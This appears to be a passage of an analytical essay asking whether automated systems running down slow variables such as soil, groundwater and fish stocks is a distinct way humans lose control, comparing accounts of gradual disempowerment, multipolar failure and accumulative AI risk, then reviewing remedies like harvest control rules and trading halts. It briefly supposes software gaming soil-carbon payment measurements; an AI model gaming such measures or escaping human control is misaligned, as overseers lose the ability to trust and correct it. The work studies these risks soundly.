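A farming company that responds to a falling water table by drilling a deeper well harms its neighbours, but it still controls its own pumps. Damage to a slow variable is therefore not always a loss of control. The claim's fourth premise, that uncorrected damage is a loss of control, needs a separate argument.

Human control requires the ability to detect a harmful change, decide how to respond and reverse it. Residents do not control the loss of their soil if they know it is thinning but have no say over the farms, or if they could overrule every farmer but don't know about the thinning. They also need to complete all three steps in the time available. Suppose a valley's soil will stay fertile for another 30 years. If people need 10 years to notice the erosion, 5 to agree on a response and 20 to change how they farm, they will take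 35 years and so lack control over the outcome, even though each step would eventually succeed.

The definition leaves open which people it refers to. Many Australians who received false debts under Robodebt knew that something was wrong but could not stop it, while the government could have ended the scheme at any time. The recipients lost control to other people. This was a serious harm, but humans in general would lose control only if nobody, inside government or outside it, could see or change what an automated system does.

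### What would make it distinct

Wearing down slow variables would be a distinct way of losing control if it could happen where the known ways are absent and needed a different remedy. A leaking roof and a burst pipe are distinct causes of a flooded house by both tests, since either can happen alone and they need different repairs. Two pipes that burst independently in different rooms pass only the first test, because closing the main valve stops the water from both.

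*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a looser test. It describes six risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it falls on outsiders, and selects several of them because each has its own combination of features. It lists gradual loss of control and environmental risk separately. In its example of gradual loss of control, AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. In its environmental example, data centres burn more fossil fuel and the damage falls on third parties.

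Soil that thins under automated management fits neither entry well. The damage builds up without a single triggering event, as Chin says of environmental risk, but it may involve many interacting systems and a threshold, which Chin associates with gradual loss of control. None of the six risks has this combination, but that is only weak evidence that the soil case is distinct. The options Chin lists for the seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, and six risks can cover at most six of them.

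Chin uses the flash crash of 2010 as the historical example of gradual loss of control because automated trading took years to spread through the market before it failed within minutes. "Gradual" there describes how people adopted the technology, whereas in the claim about slow variables it describes the damage.

### Machines that outrun people

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is. A driver may see a wall but hit it before reacting. Likewise, a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how, and by the time they do, criticism is useless.

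Wiener stressed information as much as the power to intervene. People with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Wiener considered this as great a handicap as paralysis. A person with a working off switch has a similar problem if they have no way of knowing when to use it, which is a good reason to treat detection as part of control.

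Most of Wiener's argument concerns the reaction gap, in which a loop acts faster than people can intervene. But one of his examples is a tracking gap, in which people notice a change too late. A bottle factory runs at maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because unsold bottles pile up for six months before he learns he should have stopped. He could have switched the machines off on any day in those months. The stock of unsold bottles is a slow variable. It barely changes in the time it takes to make one bottle, yet it determines whether the company survives.

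Wiener also noted that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Wiener's example of a slow one was science, in which fifty years are like a day in a person's life. This anticipates much of the claim examined here, although Wiener did not apply it to soil, water or fish.

The remedy in Wiener's article is to make sure that the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want, since they may not be able to correct it later. That would not be enough to protect an aquifer, because a controller whose purpose included preserving groundwater would still drain it if it could not measure the water level. The problem was easier at the bottle factory, where anyone could have counted the bottles in the warehouse.

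### Systems that stop needing people

Two more recent accounts attribute the loss of control to people's exclusion from the economy and other systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Critch (2021) tells a set of stories in which companies adopt software that manages their staff. Those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, replace nearly all their workers, and sell people many goods at very low prices. Even their boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve humanity. By the time people are certain they do not, everyone depends on the companies and nobody can shut them down. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen then run out.

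Critch calls the driving force a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, because the others keep going if one person stops to look in a shop window. In these stories, the process is competition to produce more. It would continue even if any one company's software were redesigned or shut down, so Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems.

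Critch tells a slow and a fast version of the story, both with the same ending, and states that such processes can arise whatever the speed of the agents involved. Slow variables matter to the ending but do not cause the events that lead to it. In Critch's stories, people lose control and the land is then ruined, whereas the claim examined here is that unnoticed damage leads to the loss of control.

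The stories also depend on very strong competition. Software that served a company's owners would presumably protect the farmland that feeds them. Competition would have to keep forcing the owners to give up their long-term interests, for example by letting the software act without consulting them because consultation would lose them business. An unmeasured aquifer can run down without such competition, even if only one farm uses it.

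The gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is about replacement more than depletion. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, and so does the citizens' power to demand an education.

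Kulveit and colleagues show how much the American economy still depends on people. Payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of the country's output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. In their scenario, labour's share falls towards zero while total output keeps growing. That growth could mask the shift in power, with human influence as the slow variable.

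Kulveit and colleagues give speed a larger role in their discussion of culture. They treat faster cultural change as a separate risk, even if AI keeps producing what people like. Customs that took centuries to develop could quickly give way to more appealing but destructive ideas, before societies learn to resist them. This is the closest match in these accounts to the claim that fast automated processes wear down slow variables. But it is a conjecture about culture, and they offer no measurements of customs eroding in this way.

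Replacement and depletion can each occur alone. An irrigation controller may put almost nobody out of work, and people in the district may keep their wages and votes while the aquifer falls. AI could also replace every worker on a farm whose soil is in excellent condition. The two will often overlap, because automation can remove a farmer who walks the fields and might notice the soil getting harder or paler. Kulveit and colleagues call for protecting human influence and estimating how much of it people have lost. This would help the soil only if some of the people who kept their influence were paying attention to the soil.

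### Harms that build up before a shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine from an accumulation of smaller harms. In the accumulative hypothesis, these harms weaken society's resilience until some event causes an irreversible collapse. As an example, Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where AI has spread manipulation and surveillance, eroded trust and eliminated many jobs. A cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust their institutions or one another fail to organise a response.

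The imaginary lake lost its resilience in the same way before it turned turbid, so slow variables are central to the account. Speed matters less, although Kasirzadeh mentions automated trading that reacts very quickly and may amplify market swings.

The accumulative hypothesis describes a collapse set off by a triggering event. Wearing down a slow variable can remove human control without a trigger or a collapse. Farms that replace lost soil fertility with ever more fertiliser may produce normal harvests for a century, while the people who depend on them lose the option of farming any other way.

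For accumulating harms, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network could monitor groundwater and topsoil in the same way. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that so many interacting harms are too complex to track by arguing that the complexity is a reason to develop better monitoring. This establishes that monitoring is needed but not that it would work, and early-warning signals for ecosystems have a poor record so far.

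The accounts compare with the claim as follows.

| Account | How people lose control | Role of speed | Role of slow variables | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | They learn too late what a machine is doing | Central | Small, except in the bottle factory | Give the machine the right purpose |
| Critch | Competition excludes them | Optional | They run out after control has gone | Reduce competitive pressure |
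| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces their labour and decisions | An added risk, mainly in culture | Human influence itself declines | Protect and measure human influence |
| Kasirzadeh | Harms weaken society until a shock | Small | Central | Monitor many sectors and share the data |
| The claim examined here | Automated loops run down something nobody tracks | Indirect | Central | Measure the slow variable and limit the total drawn from it |

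### Two valleys that lose the same soil

Two hypothetical valleys each lose 10 centimetres of topsoil over 50 years, which is close to the average rate in the American Midwest. In the informed valley, residents knew how much soil they would lose by growing maize on the slopes, and they voted to grow it anyway to pay for a hospital. They survey the soil every five years and could return the slopes to pasture within a season.

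In the automated valley, software chooses the crops, the ploughing and the fertiliser. The fertiliser keeps harvests steady, so nobody thinks to sample the soil. The residents have no say in how the software runs the farms, and the managers of the company that owns the farms no longer understand the software well enough to change what it does.

After 50 years, a soil scientist could not tell the two valleys' fields apart, but only the residents of the automated valley have lost control. The informed valley's residents may have made a bad choice, but they made it knowing about the soil loss and could have stopped it. Erosion alone therefore does not establish the fourth premise, which can hold only where people could not detect the loss, had no say in it or could not change it.

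The comparison is slightly unfair to the software because the automated and informed valleys differ both in who runs the farms and in what anyone knows. Two more valleys help separate these differences.

| Valley | Who runs the farms | Does the soil thin? | Do people know the soil's condition? | Could they change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Residents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated | Software | Yes | No | No |
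| Traditional | Residents | Yes | No | Yes, if they knew |
| Stable | Software | No | No | No |

In the traditional valley, farmers plough as their parents did and have never measured the soil. They do not control soil loss either, although no machine is involved. But they have not lost control, because they never had it. The same was true of many farmers who first ploughed the prairie. Automation can take away only as much control as people had before, and they had very little over many slow variables.

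The stable valley shows that people can lose control without any damage. Its software happens to maintain the soil, but the residents could do nothing if it stopped doing so.

If the residents got their farms back after 50 years, people in the stable valley would recover everything they had, but people in the automated valley would still be missing the 10 centimetres of soil, which may need centuries or longer to form again. Running down a slow variable can thus turn a temporary loss of control into a permanent loss of options. This is the best argument for the fourth premise, and it applies only to slow variables that recover slowly. If the residents had instead lost a fish stock that rebounded within five years, their problem would be much smaller.

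The informed valley's decision also took options away from people who had no vote. A child born there in the fortieth year can stop further erosion but cannot bring back the soil. Anyone who counts future residents among the "people" in the definition may conclude that the valley's residents gave up some human control too. That reading is consistent, but it would apply to almost every irreversible decision, including building a town on good farmland, so it does not identify a danger that comes from automation.

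### Whether it is an ordinary externality

An externality is a harm or benefit to someone outside a transaction, such as the harm to Lake Mendota's visitors from algal blooms caused by fertiliser on nearby farms. Sceptics can argue that damage to slow variables is an ordinary externality that existed long before AI, and that economists already know how to deal with it, for example by taxing the activity that causes it.

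The history of soil and fish supports much of this, because people did most of the damage without automated systems.

However, a harm can be an externality, falling on people who had no part in causing it, and still be under human control if people can detect it, decide what to do and reverse it. Ozone depletion is an example. As Chin recounts, scientists proposed in 1974 that chemicals from refrigerators and air conditioners might be destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. The damage fell on people all over the world who had no part in making or selling the appliances. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out such chemicals, and it took effect in 1989, 15 years after the warning.

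People can also lack control where there is no externality. A farmer who owns the land, intends to work it for life and unknowingly exhausts the soil bears the loss personally. A tax would not help this farmer, and it would do little in the automated valley, because nobody can tax erosion without measuring or estimating it. The usual remedies for externalities depend on detecting the harm, and changes in slow variables often go undetected.

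### The Aral Sea and the role of speed

In 1960 the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. Soviet planners diverted water from its two rivers to irrigate cotton and other crops. The lake's commercial fishery had collapsed by the early 1980s, and by 2007 the lake had shrunk to about a tenth of its former area. Officials caused this over several decades with canals and production plans, so such a loss does not require fast decisions.

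Fast decisions are not sufficient to cause the damage either, as we saw with the thermostat and the averaging principle. This objection refutes any version of the claim in which speed itself does the damage. It leaves open a weaker version in which automation does harm in other ways, such as by increasing the total amount that people extract.

The Aral Sea is also a hard case for the definition of control. Anyone in its harbours could see the water retreating. The planners had expected the lake to shrink and judged the cotton to be worth more. They could detect the loss, had decided to accept it, and for many years could have let more water through. The fishers could not stop the loss because other people had taken the decision away from them, as in Robodebt, and a better gauge would not have helped them.

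The lake's people regained the power to decide, but this restored only some of what they had lost. A dam completed in 2005 raised the water level in the small northern part of the lake, and fish returned there, but much of the southern part has become desert.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. According to Jedlička, their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what a technology is doing to them, form movements and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use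 of AI.

Jedlička calls a sufficiently strong reaction a "social singularity", meaning an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. It could redirect or even stop the technology. Jedlička also expects different outcomes in the United States, China and the European Union, whose laws and institutions differ, and doubts that disempowerment would be as global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

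Jedlička's criticism is fair in general but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also expect societies to develop some resistance to harmful ideas, though perhaps too slowly. Still, neither account examines in detail who would resist, or how.

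Changes in slow variables are also harder to resist, because resistance needs a visible signal and enough time. A weaver who lost work to a power loom knew the same day what to blame. When soil thins by two millimetres a year, no single day's loss is noticeable enough to make anyone angry. Jedlička acknowledges that some risks become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and the climate.

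In the earlier example, the harm from masking the store's decline far outweighs the benefit of public pushback. With a 15-year response time, people could cope with a loss of up to 6.7 units a year. If public anger halved that time, they could cope with 13.3. But if steady harvests hid the decline until only 20 units remained before the threshold, the limit would fall to 2.7 units a year, even with the faster response.

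The prospect of pushback is therefore a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment than to the wearing down of slow variables, because people readily notice when they lose their jobs. Even if protesters in the automated valley won back every lost job, the ploughing might not change.

### Whether adoption is too slow to matter

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform economies over decades. They think the pace is limited by how quickly people, organisations and institutions can change, even if the software improves. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, partly because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people may have time to notice and correct its effects on soil and water.

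Slow adoption makes some dangers less likely, such as a sudden change in pumping across a whole region. It also gives governments time to set up monitoring before most farms automate. But forty years is a short time for soil, and the automated valley would lose eight centimetres of it in that period.

The share of farms that automate may also be a poor guide to how much automation affects an aquifer. Suppose an aquifer gains 40 units of water a year and farmers pump 42. The largest fifth of the farms, which account for 60 per cent of the pumping, install automated controllers. If the controllers lead them to pump a quarter more, total pumping rises to 48.3 units and the annual loss roughly quadruples, from 2 units to 8.3. National surveys of AI use would miss this increase because they count firms rather than the water those firms pump.

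Many of the relevant loops do not use recent AI. An irrigation controller can run on a timer and a few fixed rules. Slow adoption of advanced AI is good evidence against rapid replacement of human workers, but it has little bearing on equipment that farms already own.

### A distinct mechanism, an amplifier or a redescription

Whether the claim describes a distinct mechanism depends on which account it is compared with. It passes both tests in principle against the accounts by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues. An aquifer can run down under a single farm whose owner faces little competition and still employs people, and reducing competition or adding jobs would not get the water measured. The claim is less independent of Wiener's account, because his bottle factory already contains a machine, a slowly growing stock and an owner who learns about it too late. It also needs much the same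 remedy as Kasirzadeh's account.

A bigger difficulty is that there is no well-documented case of automated loops running down a slow variable that people had previously kept under control. The automated valley is still a thought experiment, and Robodebt is not such a case because the government kept the power to stop it.

The claim does more than redescribe known risks, though, because it gives a reason to look at natural stores as well. A government that tracks wages, election turnout, cyberattacks and the stability of its banks could see no problem in any of them while automated farms emptied an aquifer. Kasirzadeh's network could include the aquifer, but only if someone had thought to add it, and the harms in the 2040 scenario are social and economic.

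The evidence best fits the view that automation amplifies known problems. The oldest of these is that people deplete resources they do not measure. Automation can make this worse by increasing extraction, by keeping harvests steady as the soil declines, or by removing the people who would have noticed the decline. It can also reduce the problem, as automated soil sampling might.

Depletion may in turn make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse. People who had lost influence over an automated economy might regain it through an election or a strike. But if the economy had meanwhile exhausted their soil and groundwater, their land could no longer feed them without the fertiliser, pumps and imported food that the automated companies supplied.

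## Ways to make fast decisions answer to slow variables

Slowing a machine down helps only if its speed causes the harm. If the machine doesn't account for a slow variable, it needs different data or a different limit, and if people respond too late, they need a quicker procedure. The results of each remedy are therefore also evidence about the cause of the harm.

### Slowing the loop

Stock exchanges have long interrupted fast trading on purpose. As *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains, US exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Each share also has a price band, which can be as narrow as 5 per cent either side of its average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its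 edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

A trading halt narrows the reaction gap by giving people time to notice a fall in prices and cancel their orders, but not enough time to understand why prices fell. Regulators took months to understand the flash crash.

Studies disagree about whether halts calm a market. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found that prices fluctuated less after halts on European trading venues in 2016, though the gap between buying and selling prices widened. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange helped traders settle on a price during the break but made prices fluctuate more afterwards.

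Studies of the four market-wide halts of March 2020 also disagree. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which the exchanges' own trade association published, reports that returns stabilised and trading costs fell. Four halts in one month of a pandemic are too few to resolve the disagreement.

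A halt can also hasten a fall, because traders who fear being locked in may sell first. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model of this "magnet effect" and found support for it in market data. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts, with a short pause after a 5 per cent fall and closure for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility. By contrast, *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that American traders held back just before the halts of March 2020. China's closely spaced triggers may explain some of the difference.

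A halt of this kind would do almost nothing for soil, because fifteen minutes without erosion would save a Midwest field about a twenty-thousandth of a millimetre of topsoil. The trigger would also miss gradual loss, because it compares each day with the day before. An index could fall 6 per cent a day, and so lose 46 per cent in ten days, without setting it off. This matters little in a market, where everyone watches the price, but a soil rule that worked this way would have a shifting baseline.

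A pause can restore a living resource if it lasts long enough. Oliver, Oleson and colleagues, in *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures*, studied 36 closures in south-west Madagascar, each covering about a fifth of a village's fishing area for two to seven months. Catches and village fishing income rose, and the extra landings were worth more than the catch people gave up. Octopuses grow fast enough to benefit from a few months' rest, but a field that formed 0.1 millimetres of soil a year would need 19 years without any erosion to replace what it loses in one average year of Midwest farming.

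### Putting the stock into the decision

The obvious remedy for a loop that ignores a slow variable is to make its decisions depend on that variable. Fisheries do this with a **harvest control rule**, a formula that sets a catch limit from an estimate of the fish stock. People agree on the formula before they know the next estimate.

The rule needs two reference levels. The target is the stock that managers want to maintain, and the limit is the level below which they want no fishing at all. Each year then follows the same steps:

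1. Scientists estimate the stock from surveys and catch records.
2. They compare the estimate with the limit and the target.
3. The formula gives the share of the stock that boats may take.
4. Managers multiply that share by the estimate to get a catch in tonnes and divide it among the boats.

Take the invented fishery from the discussion of accumulation, with an unfished stock of 1,000 tonnes and a largest sustainable catch of 100 tonnes a year at a stock of 500. Let the target be 500 tonnes and the limit 200. At or above the target, boats may take 20 per cent of the stock B. Between the limit and the target, the share is

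h = 0.2 · (B − 200) / 300

The table compares this rule with a fixed catch of 100 tonnes. All amounts are in tonnes.

| Stock | Share caught | Catch under the rule | Natural growth | Change in stock under the rule | Change with a fixed catch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20% | 120 | 96 | −24 | −4 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 13.3% | 53 | 96 | +43 | −4 |
| 300 | 6.7% | 20 | 84 | +64 | −16 |
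| 200 | 0% | 0 | 64 | +64 | −36 |

When the stock is at its target, both policies keep it there. If a few bad years reduce it to 400 tonnes, the rule rebuilds it, while the fixed catch makes it fall faster and faster. The rule's drawback is that the catch and the crews' incomes vary a great deal. But because the catch falls as soon as the stock does, it reveals the decline instead of masking it.

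The rule works only as well as the stock estimate. Suppose scientists always overestimate the stock by 50 per cent, as they might after years of overlooking small improvements in the boats. The stock would then settle at about 316 tonnes, while the scientists believed it was at 474, not far below the target. The rule would still prevent a collapse, but it would keep the stock well below its most productive level without anyone realising.

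Many fisheries agencies in Europe, North America and Australasia use rules of this kind. Regularly assessed stocks supply about half of the world's marine catch, and on average they have grown since about 2000, most clearly where management is strict. This growth is encouraging, but it does not show how much the formula contributed, because countries that adopt such rules also tend to pay for surveys and inspectors. Stocks that nobody assesses are probably doing worse.

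### A slow limit on a fast controller

In **nested control**, a slow outer loop measures the slow variable and sets a limit, and a fast inner loop makes decisions within that limit. The inner loop needs no model of the aquifer or the fish stock because it only has to stay within the limit.

Suppose an aquifer gains 40 units of water a year, and managers want to keep it at 1,000 units. Once a year they measure its level y and allow the farms' controllers to pump

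L = 40 + 0.1 · (y − 1,000)

If the aquifer has fallen to 950 units, the controllers may pump a combined 35 units. They can still decide every minute which field gets the water. The shortfall shrinks by a tenth each year, so it halves in about seven years.

This arrangement can compensate for a wrong estimate of the inflow. If the managers wrongly believe that the aquifer gains 45 units a year and fix pumping at 45, the aquifer loses five units a year and after 30 years reaches the threshold in the earlier example, a loss of 150 units. If they use the same wrong estimate in the formula, the limit tightens as the level falls, and the loss stops at 50 units. But the formula cannot correct for a wrong reading of the level. If the gauge also read 100 units too high, the aquifer would fall by 150 units, exactly to the threshold.

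Peru's anchoveta fishery, the largest in the world, is close to a real example, though people run most of it. The government caps the total catch for each season of about three months, and every vessel has a fixed share of the cap (Englander 2022, *Information and Spillovers from Targeting Policy in Peru's Anchoveta Fishery*). In the first season of 2017, when the cap was 2.8 million tonnes, a vessel with a share of 0.22858 per cent could land about 6,400 tonnes. The quotas weaken the incentive to race because no boat gains a larger share by fishing first. Englander cites several studies in which quotas of this type increased fish stocks and made collapse less likely.

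Peru's cap limits the tonnes caught, but not how many of the fish are juveniles. Catching a tonne of juveniles reduces the future stock more than catching a tonne of adults, because the juveniles have not yet bred. The government therefore added a second, faster control.

### Closures that follow the fish

Dynamic ocean management uses near-real-time data to guide where people fish. *Dynamic ocean management increases the efficiency and efficacy of fisheries management* describes some of its forms. Managers may close single cells of a grid when boats there catch too many unwanted animals (bycatch), and some of these closures change daily. Managers may also make boats move on after a haul with too much bycatch, or close areas with the ocean conditions that protected species prefer.

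The Nereus Program's *Dynamic ocean management can reduce fisheries bycatch* reports that small, short closures were up to three times more efficient than coarser ones at reducing bycatch, or unwanted catch. A conference abstract on the same research explains that the closures were simulated, and that boats lost less of their target catch as the closures became finer. ECO Magazine's summary of a later analysis, *Shifting Ocean Closures Best Way to Protect Animals from Accidental Catch*, says that closures that move with the bycatch are much more effective than permanent ones. The analysis itself, *Trade-offs between bycatch and target catches in static versus dynamic fishery closures* (Pons, Watson and colleagues, 2022), warns that many regions might find moving closures difficult to introduce and enforce.

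Practice lags behind. EcoCast is a daily map that shows Californian crews where they are likely to find swordfish without catching protected species. Seary, Nazario and colleagues (2024) found in a preliminary evaluation, *Can Dynamic Ocean Management tools prove useful for a fishery*, that half of the skippers they surveyed knew about the map but had not yet used it. The gillnet fishery it was designed for is due to close by 2027. Smith and colleagues (2021), who tested closure strategies for several species, suggest that closures may work best alongside other ways of reducing bycatch.

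Peru's government made 410 fast closures between 2017 and 2019. Vessels immediately report the share of juveniles in each haul. When that share is high in an area, an official draws a rectangle around the hauls on a digital map, software calculates the boundary, and the area closes for three to five days.

Englander estimates that the closures increased the total catch of juveniles by 48 per cent. He wrote an algorithm that imitated the government's rule and picked out areas the government might have closed. He then used more detailed data from fishing companies to find areas with similar fish, and compared those left open with those closed only because the vessels' samples happened to contain more juveniles. Boats caught fewer juveniles inside the closed areas, but many more just before a closure began, just outside its boundary and after it ended.

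Everyone could tell from the closures where the fish were. On an average day, the chance that any boat catches anchoveta in a given square of sea about 11 kilometres across is 0.5 per cent. If a boat caught some there the day before, the chance is 31 per cent. Crews who had not fished in an area the day before the announcement increased their juvenile catch by 87 per cent, while the closure made no difference to crews who had already been there. This is good evidence for Englander's explanation, since only the first group learned anything new.

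The government had earlier judged the policy a success. *Temporary Fishing Closures Saved 206,000 tonnes of Juvenile Anchovy* (Towers, 2015) reported the government's claim that 150 closures in the first season of 2015 had saved that amount. The two figures cover different years, and the vessels' electronic reports came into use only in 2017. Still, any estimate that counts the fish spared inside a closure but not those caught around it will be too high.

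In April 2026 the government extended the closures and then, as a slower backstop, suspended the season. *The first anchovy fishing season 2026 in north central Peru* (WeAreAquaculture, 2026) reports that boats had by then landed only 23 per cent of the allowed catch, and that the estimated juvenile catch was more than 167,000 tonnes out of about 440,000. Suspending the whole season leaves no neighbouring water open to the fleet, but it costs the industry far more than a closure of a few days.

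Peru's closure policy failed because boats could profit from the announcements, even though the government reacted within days and had better data than most fisheries. Faster closures would not have removed that incentive. Englander argues that a tax on catching juveniles could have, but the industry opposes one. Better information can also do harm without any closures. *The Value of Information in a Congested Fishery*, by Englander, Karp and Simon, shows that it can draw boats to the same place, where they get in one another's way and the fishery loses value.

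### When people game the measure

Peru's government used data reported by fishing vessels to decide where they could fish, and the vessels faced no penalty for inaccurate reports during the years Englander studied. He had to correct for misreporting by comparing the vessels' data with data from independent inspectors. The government did not use the inspectors' data when choosing closures.

Payments for soil carbon would create a similar temptation. A farmer could take the first samples from the poorest corner of a field and later ones from the richest. Moving manure to the field that earns payments could also raise its carbon without adding any to the farm as a whole. Software that maximised the payment might find such tricks sooner than a person would.

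Independent samplers who choose sites at random can prevent the first trick, and measuring the whole farm can prevent the second, but both cost money. Soil carbon also takes years to measure, so a payment based on one year's reading would mostly reward luck.

### Choosing what to measure

The Stockholm Resilience Centre acknowledges that Biggs and co-authors' principle "manage slow variables and feedbacks" is often difficult to apply because people struggle to identify the key variables and feedbacks. It suggests maintaining "regulating services" as a proxy. These are the things an ecosystem does to keep conditions stable, such as purifying water or preventing floods. If a wetland still cleans the water passing through it, most of its slow variables are probably in reasonable condition.

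This advice is practical, but a stand-in can mislead people just as a steady harvest or the imaginary lake's clear water can. It is safer to start with a short list of what a loop uses up. An irrigation controller draws on groundwater, for example, and a fishing fleet draws on the breeding stock. Such a list is easier to make than a model of the whole ecosystem, but it will miss variables that change as a side effect, such as salt building up in irrigated soil.

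The Stockholm Resilience Centre also recommends adding missing feedbacks. For example, a water charge that rose as the water table fell would make a cost-minimising controller respond to the aquifer's condition, even if it had no data on why the price had changed. But farmers who could afford the charge would keep pumping, so the charge might have to be very high to protect the aquifer.

*Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, June 2026) proposes that developers map the ecological and social system around a product before they design it, and write down how its output is meant to change that system. They would then test for side effects such as increased consumption, and compare the product with simpler tools and with no AI. After release, someone would monitor how people and ecosystems responded, with conditions for withdrawing the product fixed in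 advance.

The paper works through one hypothetical example, software that plans patrols against poachers. Developers usually judge such software by how many poachers it detects. Pérez-Ortiz would also judge it by whether species recover under stress, whether local people still cooperate, whether violence rises, how costs and benefits are shared, and whether the park keeps other ways of protecting wildlife. The paper reports no trial, and Pérez-Ortiz concedes that many of these are hard to measure.

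Pérez-Ortiz also offers the falsifiable hypothesis that AI optimised for narrow goals in complex settings is more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. The proposed test is whether systems designed on the new principles do better than conventional ones. That would test the principles but not quite the hypothesis, because a conventional system could reduce instability and still do worse than a new one.

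Increased consumption is one of the easiest proposed side effects to measure, and the evidence on it is mixed. Pérez-Ortiz cites estimates that self-driving electric cars would cut emissions from driving by 21 per cent but raise total emissions by about 8 per cent, once manufacturing and extra travel are included. But Englander cites a review that found no empirical evidence that better energy efficiency increases total energy use. A review of past experience is stronger evidence than an estimate for cars that few people own yet, though findings about energy efficiency may be a poor guide to irrigation or fishing.

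### Responding sooner

In the store example, people needed 15 years to agree on a correction and carry it out, and could cope with a loss of at most 6.7 units a year. Suppose agreeing took 12 of those years. If they had agreed in advance on what to do when the store fell by 50 units, they would need only three years to act and could cope with a loss of up to 33 units a year. A perfect gauge without a faster response would raise the limit to only ten units a year.

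Harvest control rules work partly because it is easier to agree on a formula while nobody knows whose income it will cut. But governments may suspend the formula when the cut comes, as fishing industries have often pressed them to do. A fixed response can also start too easily. If it depended on early-warning signals, most of the alarms might be false, so the first step should be cheap and easy to reverse, such as a survey or a temporary limit on new wells.

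Sharing authority might also shorten the delay. In **polycentric governance**, many bodies make decisions at different levels. They are formally independent but depend on one another in practice. For example, a village might manage its own wells within limits set by a river basin authority. Cumming argues that such a system could in theory combine local knowledge with coordination across borders, but that researchers still lack the basic knowledge to design one deliberately.

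If Newfoundland's inshore fishers had controlled their own bays, they could have acted on the shortage of cod they saw, but they could not have stopped the offshore trawlers. They would have needed a way to force a review of the whole stock.

The best-known evidence for shared authority comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that had maintained common pastures and irrigation canals for centuries, often with small local bodies nested inside larger ones. These cases show that such arrangements can last, but not how often they succeed. Most developed over generations, and none involved automated controllers. Adding more bodies can also cause delays if each must approve a limit before it takes effect.

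New rules can cause damage before they take effect. Cumming notes that changes to Australian land-clearing laws under the Vegetation Management Act of 1999 may have unintentionally set off a wave of deforestation. One possible reason is that landowners cleared trees while they still could, much as traders may sell before a trading halt and Peruvian boats fished before a closure. A government that plans to limit pumping could reduce a similar rush by basing each farm's allowance on what it pumped before the announcement. This would reward the farms that had pumped the most, so it might make the limit harder to agree on.
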